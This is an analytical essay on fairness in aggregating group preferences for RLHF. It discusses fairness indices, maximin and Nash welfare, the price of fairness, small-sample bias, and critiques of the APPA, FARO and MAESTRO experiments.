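Some studies test a model with the same scores they used to train it. *APPA* trains a model to match a predictor's estimates of each group's survey answers, then uses the same predictor to evaluate the result. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, also uses its training rewards as the alignment scores.

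If the predictor estimates that 70% of Egyptians would choose an option when only 40% would, the test gives a perfect score to a model that learns to output 70% and a lower score to one that correctly outputs 40%. *APPA* tests on new questions, which shows whether training carries over to them but doesn't reveal the predictor's mistakes.

The researchers used a predictor because many countries have no data for many questions. They could still have tested the model on questions with real survey answers. The MaxMin-RLHF experiment had a related weakness, because GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the trained models.

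### Average, minimum and spread

Once a developer has a score for each group, the average shows how well the model serves the groups overall, and the minimum shows how well it serves the worst-off group. The simplest measure of how unequal the scores are is the gap between the highest and the lowest.

*APPA* instead uses a fairness index based on the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean:

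$$\mathrm{FI}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CoV}^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all groups have the same score and falls as their scores become more unequal. The table shows the index for the running example, with equal weight for each group and a bad answer, V, added.

| Answer | Large group | Small group | Average | Minimum | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
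| Y | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| V | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

V has a higher fairness index than Y, although both groups are much worse off with V. V also has the same index as Z, although Z is worth almost three times as much to each group.

A fairness index can rise even when the model serves groups worse. When *APPA* fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on majority answers before reinforcement learning, the model's fairness index for ranking survey options rose from 0.827 to 0.831. Its average score fell from 0.461 to 0.339, which is below the previous lowest country score of 0.434. The lowest country score fell to 0.329.

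The index also needs scores with a meaningful zero point. Adding 1 to both groups' scores raises X's index from 0.61 to 0.93, although the gap between the groups is unchanged. Because *APPA* calculates the index for each question before averaging, two groups that take turns getting 1 and 0 have an index of only 0.5, even if their average scores are equal. A developer who reports the index should therefore always report the average and the minimum with it.

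### Parity and welfare

A parity rule limits the differences between groups, whereas a welfare function rewards serving them better. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply parity to reward models. Their method, FARO, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss and increases it as long as the difference between groups exceeds a chosen tolerance. It has three versions:

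- Demographic parity compares the average probability that the reward model gives to each group's recorded choices.
- Equalized odds makes this comparison separately for the choices that the reward model predicts correctly and those it gets wrong.
- Counterfactual fairness compares people who share a trait that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

Suppose a reward model gives an average probability of 0.90 to the large group's choices and 0.70 to the small group's, and that 0.70 is the best possible figure for the small group because its members disagree more. If demographic parity allows a gap of at most 0.05, it requires lowering the large group's figure to 0.75, which helps nobody. Philosophers call this leveling down. Maximin would not require it, because making the large group worse off doesn't raise the minimum. FARO's fairness constraint alone would allow lowering both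 groups to 0.60, but FARO wouldn't do so because it also trains the model to predict choices accurately.

Choi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the difference between groups can exceed the tolerance. Part of the limit comes from imperfect optimization and shrinks with more computation. The rest is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group's dataset.

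One study trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The demographic parity version reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. Parity makes sense for these questions because the correct answer shouldn't depend on the race or religion of the person described. But these results don't show whether the groups in PRISM would be more satisfied with the model's answers.

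### Why the lowest observed score is usually too low

The minimum is a better guide to the worst-off group than a fairness index, but small samples make it misleading. Suppose ten groups each compare a new model with a baseline 50 times, and every group's true win rate is 50%. Each observed rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}=0.071.$$

The lowest of ten independent estimates is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors below the true value. The lowest observed win rate therefore averages about 39% and the highest about 61%, an apparent gap of 22 points, even though the model serves every group equally well.

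| Comparisons per group | Standard error | Average lowest rate among ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 39.1% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 44.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47.6% |
| 6,000 | 0.6 points | 49.0% |

Unequal samples are another problem, since a small minority can easily look like the worst-served group just because researchers collected less data from it. If nine of the groups make 1,000 comparisons each and the tenth makes only 50, the tenth will have the lowest observed rate more than a third of the time by chance alone.

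Even large studies can have few comparisons per model in each group. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of 22 demographic groups. But they tested 28 models, so each model appeared in an average of only 132 to 188 comparisons per group.

A developer needs about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true win rate in one group chosen beforehand is 40% rather than 50%. Testing all ten groups requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 330 per group. These figures assume independent comparisons, so the developer needs more if each person supplies several or if many people judge the same few prompts.

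Developers can also correct for the bias in three ways:

- **Compare the minimum with what chance would produce.** With ten groups and 50 comparisons each, a group has to win 15 or fewer before its result is unusual at the 5% level. A rate of 39% is no evidence of unequal service.
- **Use new data for the worst group.** The developer identifies the group with the lowest rate in one set of comparisons and measures its rate in another. In the example, the second measurement averages 50%.
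- **Use partial pooling.** This method, which Petrova and colleagues use, moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard error is 7.1, it keeps a third of each observed difference. An observed rate of 39% then becomes about 46%.

Partial pooling reduces false alarms, but it can also make a small group that the model serves badly look closer to average. A developer who sees a low raw score for a small group should collect more ratings from its members before attributing the score to chance.

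## What protecting the worst-off group costs on average

Once a developer has reliable scores for each group, they can work out how much average satisfaction a fairer model gives up. The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable average that a developer loses by following a fairer rule:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{best average}-\text{average under the fairer rule}}{\text{best average}}.$$

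In the running example, answer X has the highest weighted average, 0.74. Nash welfare selects Y, which averages 0.65, 12% lower than X. Maximin selects Z, which averages 0.55, 26% lower than X.

The loss in average value doesn't measure how much the worst-off group gains. Moving from X to Y lowers the average by 0.09 and raises the small group's value by 0.35. Moving from Y to Z lowers the average by another 0.10 but raises the small group's value by only 0.10. In the earlier example with ten groups, maximin lowered the average by 53% and raised the worst-off group's value by 0.01.

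The percentage loss in average score, like Nash welfare, depends on where the scale's zero is set. In the running example, adding 1 to every score reduces Z's loss from 26% to 11%, so a percentage calculated from raw reward scores means little.

### How high the price can go

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, started from a practical problem in air traffic control. Researchers had designed flight schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but regulators adopted almost none of them, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. The paper asks how much efficiency a fairer allocation can cost. For $n$ groups whose values count equally, the price is at most

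$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ under maximin},\qquad 1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ under Nash welfare}.$$

| Groups | Maximin, at most | Nash welfare, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The maximin figures are exact worst cases. The Nash figures are exact only when the number of groups is a perfect square, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) derives the exact worst case for other numbers of groups.

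Suppose one group values answer A at 1 and answer C at 0, while a second group values A at 0.5 and C at 1. Always giving A yields a total of 1.5. The maximin policy gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, so each group's expected value is 0.67. The total is then 1.33, which is 11.1% lower, the limit for two groups.

This example and the bounds both rely on lotteries. Bertsimas and colleagues assume that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Without mixtures, maximin can lose close to 100% of the highest possible average, even with two groups. Suppose the groups value text A at (1, 0.01), B at (0.02, 0.02) and C at (0.01, 1). A developer who follows maximin and must publish one fixed text has to choose B, which loses 96% of the highest possible average. A coin toss between A and C would give each group an expected value of 0.505, which equals that highest average.

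The bounds also assume that every group has the same highest achievable value. In the running example, those values are 0.90 and 0.55, and the large group has four times the small group's weight, so choosing Z can lower the average by more than the 11.1% limit. With equal weights, Y would have the highest average, and choosing Z instead would lower the average by only 4%.

Protecting the worst-off group can substantially lower average welfare when groups differ in size. Suppose two groups want opposite answers, and each values its favorite at 1 and the other answer at 0. If the minority's share of users is $s$, always giving the majority's favorite yields an average of $1-s$. Maximin requires a coin toss, which gives everyone an expected 0.5. Compared with always giving the majority's favorite, the coin toss lowers the average by 0% when the groups are equal in size, 37.5% when the minority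 is 20% of users, and 49% when it is 1%.

A good compromise answer reduces the loss in average welfare from protecting the minority. If both groups value a third answer at 0.7, maximin selects it, and the loss with a 20% minority falls from 37.5% to 12.5%. If both groups value it at 0.8 or more, protecting the minority doesn't lower the average at all.

### Experiments that combine scores from separate groups

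Two papers by the same researchers compare ways of combining groups' scores in federated training. They are *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, from 2025, and the 2026 paper that introduced APPA. Before training, the groups jointly fit a model that predicts how each group would answer survey questions. Training then repeats four steps:

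1. A central server has the language model answer survey questions, either by estimating how popular each option is or by ranking the options.
2. Each group scores the answers by how closely they match its own predicted opinions.
3. The groups send back only their scores, and the server combines them into one reward for each question.
4. The server updates the language model with PPO.

The server can combine the groups' scores by averaging them, taking the minimum, or weighting the groups adaptively. The adaptive rule keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past scores and gives the group a weight $\alpha_g$ proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. A group whose running average is 0.10 below another's therefore gets 2.7 times the other's weight, while a gap of 0.01 gives it only 11% more. The weights go into a version of the exponential family, $\log\big(\frac1G\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$,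 where $r_g$ is group $g$'s score and $G$ is the number of groups. When the groups' scores for a question are nearly equal, the server uses their plain average instead.

The 2025 comparison used Gemma-2-2B and treated countries in GlobalOpinionQA as groups. The choice of rule made little difference to the worst-off country. When the model estimated how popular each answer option was, and the reward was based on the distance between its estimates and each country's actual responses, the average, minimum and adaptive rules all produced an average distance of 0.05 and a worst distance of 0.06.

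On a ranking-task score that gives more credit for placing the top options correctly, the worst-off country got 0.47 under the average rule, 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.44 under the minimum rule. It still got 0.45 under a rule that rewarded the model only for its highest score from any country. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule the best worst-country score, 0.61, but the results table lists 0.61 as the average over countries.

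The APPA experiments added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the American demographic groups in OpinionQA. The next table shows the results for estimating popularity. Each cell gives the average score across groups, then the lowest group's score, where 1 is a perfect match. The two surveys use different similarity measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
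|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| American groups, Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| American groups, Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

Qwen was the exception on the American groups, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780. The researchers attribute this to the model's small size. But the same model did best with APPA on the countries, so size can't be the whole explanation.

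Ranking was harder, and the results were more mixed:

| Groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| American groups, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
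| American groups, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| American groups, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The researchers report that APPA improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over the average rule. The 28% gain is in the first row, where the score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. The worst-off country had scored 0.434 with the original model, before this training, so most of the gain makes up for the drop in its score under the average rule.

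### Why training on the minimum can lower the minimum

APPA had a higher average than the average rule in 10 of the 11 rows, and a higher minimum than the minimum rule in 9. This is puzzling because, if training worked perfectly, no model could have a higher average than one trained on the average, or a higher minimum than one trained on the minimum.

Part of the explanation may be that the minimum used in training differs from the one in the tables. During training, the server takes the lowest group score on each question, while the tables report the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Suppose a model answers two questions for two countries. It can give a compromise worth 0.5 to both countries each time, or favor a different country on each question, scoring (1, 0.3) and then (0.3, 1). The compromise has the higher minimum on each question, 0.5 against 0.3, but favoring each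 country in turn gives both a higher average, 0.65 against 0.5.

| Model | Average of the per-question minimums | Lowest country average |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises on both questions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Favors each country once | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The minimum rule ranks the compromises higher, but the model that favors each country once has a better reported minimum and average. This is the difference between ex post and ex ante welfare. APPA's weights depend on each group's past average, so APPA optimizes the reported minimum more directly. If this mismatch explains APPA's advantage, that advantage is not an argument against maximin over group averages, which MaxMin-RLHF uses.

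The mismatch can't explain why the average rule did so poorly on averages, because averaging over groups and questions gives the same result in either order. The more likely cause is unreliable training. On the countries, Qwen averaged 0.730 before reinforcement learning and 0.726 after training on the average, so training didn't improve it. APPA raised the same model to 0.824. That gap of almost 0.10 shows that one training run failed, but it doesn't measure how much protecting the worst-off group lowers the average.

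In the popularity task with countries, the groups' scores became so similar by the end of training that APPA's switching rule had the server mostly using the plain average. The average rule had used that reward from the start, yet its models ended with lower average scores than APPA's. The order in which a model learns about the groups may matter, or the gap may be partly chance, since the results tables don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

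Another disadvantage of the minimum rule is that the reward for each question comes from a single group, and a small change in the model's answer can change which group that is. Successive updates may then move the model in different directions. The server also discards the information in the other groups' scores, whereas APPA gives every group some weight in every update.

Only a few comparisons appear to show a real trade-off between the lowest score and the average. When Gemma ranked options for the American groups, APPA's lowest score was 0.006 above the average rule's, and its average was 0.015 lower, or 3%. With Llama on the same task, the minimum rule's lowest score was 0.009 above APPA's, but its average was 13% lower. When Llama ranked options for the countries, most of the minimum rule's loss was avoidable. Its average was 14% below the average rule's, while APPA did better than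 both rules on both measures.

Researchers could separate these explanations by reporting the average of the per-question minimums, which the minimum rule is meant to raise. If the model trained on the minimum scores highest on that average, the mismatch is probably responsible for its low reported minimum. If APPA scores higher there too, training on the minimum worked poorly. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

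### Blending the average with the worst case

A developer can also limit the drop in average performance by including both the average and the minimum in the objective. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-group objective may be too conservative and may reduce average performance. They propose a version with a parameter that trades the worst group's loss against the average loss, but leave open how to set it.

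The same idea works for group values. One simple form maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_g w_gV_g+\lambda\min_g V_g .$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the utilitarian sum, and at $\lambda=1$ it is maximin. In the running example, X scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.20, Y between 0.20 and 0.50, and Z above 0.50. $\lambda$ is easier to interpret than the exponent of a power mean because it sets an exchange rate between the average and the minimum. To raise the minimum by one point, a developer with $\lambda=0.5$ would give up one point of the average, while one with $\lambda=0.2$ would give up a quarter of a point.

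A blend also limits the influence of people who dislike everything. In the earlier example with a hard-to-please 1% of users, maximin chose a model whose average was 78% below the best. The blend still chooses the best model for the other 99% unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.77. But it compares the groups' scores directly, so, like maximin, it needs them to be on a shared scale.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) applies worst-case training to a different problem. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow any requested balance between objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The balance appears in the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

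Training on a fixed mixture of balances between objectives can neglect some balances, and developers don't know in advance which ones will be hard. When Lee and colleagues concentrated training on requests for an even balance, the model handled harmlessness and helpfulness well but offered a much poorer range of trade-offs between humor and helpfulness. Concentrating on requests that strongly favored one objective fixed this.

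MAESTRO therefore adjusts the mixture as it trains. It starts by giving every balance equal probability. In each round, it samples some balances, measures the weighted reward the model receives for each, and raises the probability of those with the lowest rewards. It then trains the model with PPO on balances drawn from the new mixture. Limits on the mixture's parameters keep the mixture from concentrating entirely on one balance.

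MAESTRO produced the best range of trade-offs in most tests on two dialogue datasets and a summarization task. Training took about 9 GPU hours, less than half of what the next most efficient method used and about a tenth of what it took to train a separate model for each trade-off.

The model can respond differently to each request, and the balances are between objectives rather than groups of people, so the result is better evidence about group-conditioned models than about a single compromise. The method also targets low rewards rather than room to improve, a weakness it shares with group-robust training.

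### When to expect a low or high price

Protecting the worst-off group should reduce average performance only slightly when the model serves that group badly because it lacks training, rather than because other people want the opposite. Examples include a dialect that the model misunderstands, or the bird photographs, where worst-group training barely lowered average accuracy. The drop should also be near zero when a group-conditioned model has enough capacity, or when one answer can satisfy everybody. MaxMin-RLHF likewise showed no visible drop compared with evenly pooled training.

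Protecting the worst-off group should lower average welfare a lot when groups have to share an answer, want opposite things and have no good compromise, especially if the worst-off group is small. The loss can be even larger if that group gains little from any answer, or if the developer recognizes many groups and one of them always disagrees with the rest.

The survey experiments were unlikely to show a large drop in the average score from protecting the worst-off group. Before training, Gemma's score for the worst-off country in the popularity task was only 0.01 below the average, so the countries' interests hardly conflicted. The 2025 paper notes that its survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. Neither paper includes feedback from people in these groups on whether they noticed a difference. Bakker and colleagues did ask people, and found that changing the welfare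 function did not measurably help the least satisfied member.

The largest model in the APPA experiments had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, and it only estimated or ranked fixed survey options. A larger model writing freely might find compromises that a small one cannot, such as a short answer followed by optional detail. Protecting the worst-off group would then reduce the average less. But open-ended answers also differ in length, tone and moral outlook, which gives groups more to disagree about. The researchers leave long-form writing, code and creative work to future studies.

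A better test would use groups with known conflicts and a large model that writes full answers. Researchers would train it several times at each of several values of $\lambda$, from the pure average to the pure minimum, and have members of each group rate the results. They could then plot the highest average found for each level of the minimum. They should also train a group-conditioned model on the same data. If it does much better for every group, most of the drop in the average comes from requiring one answer for everyone.
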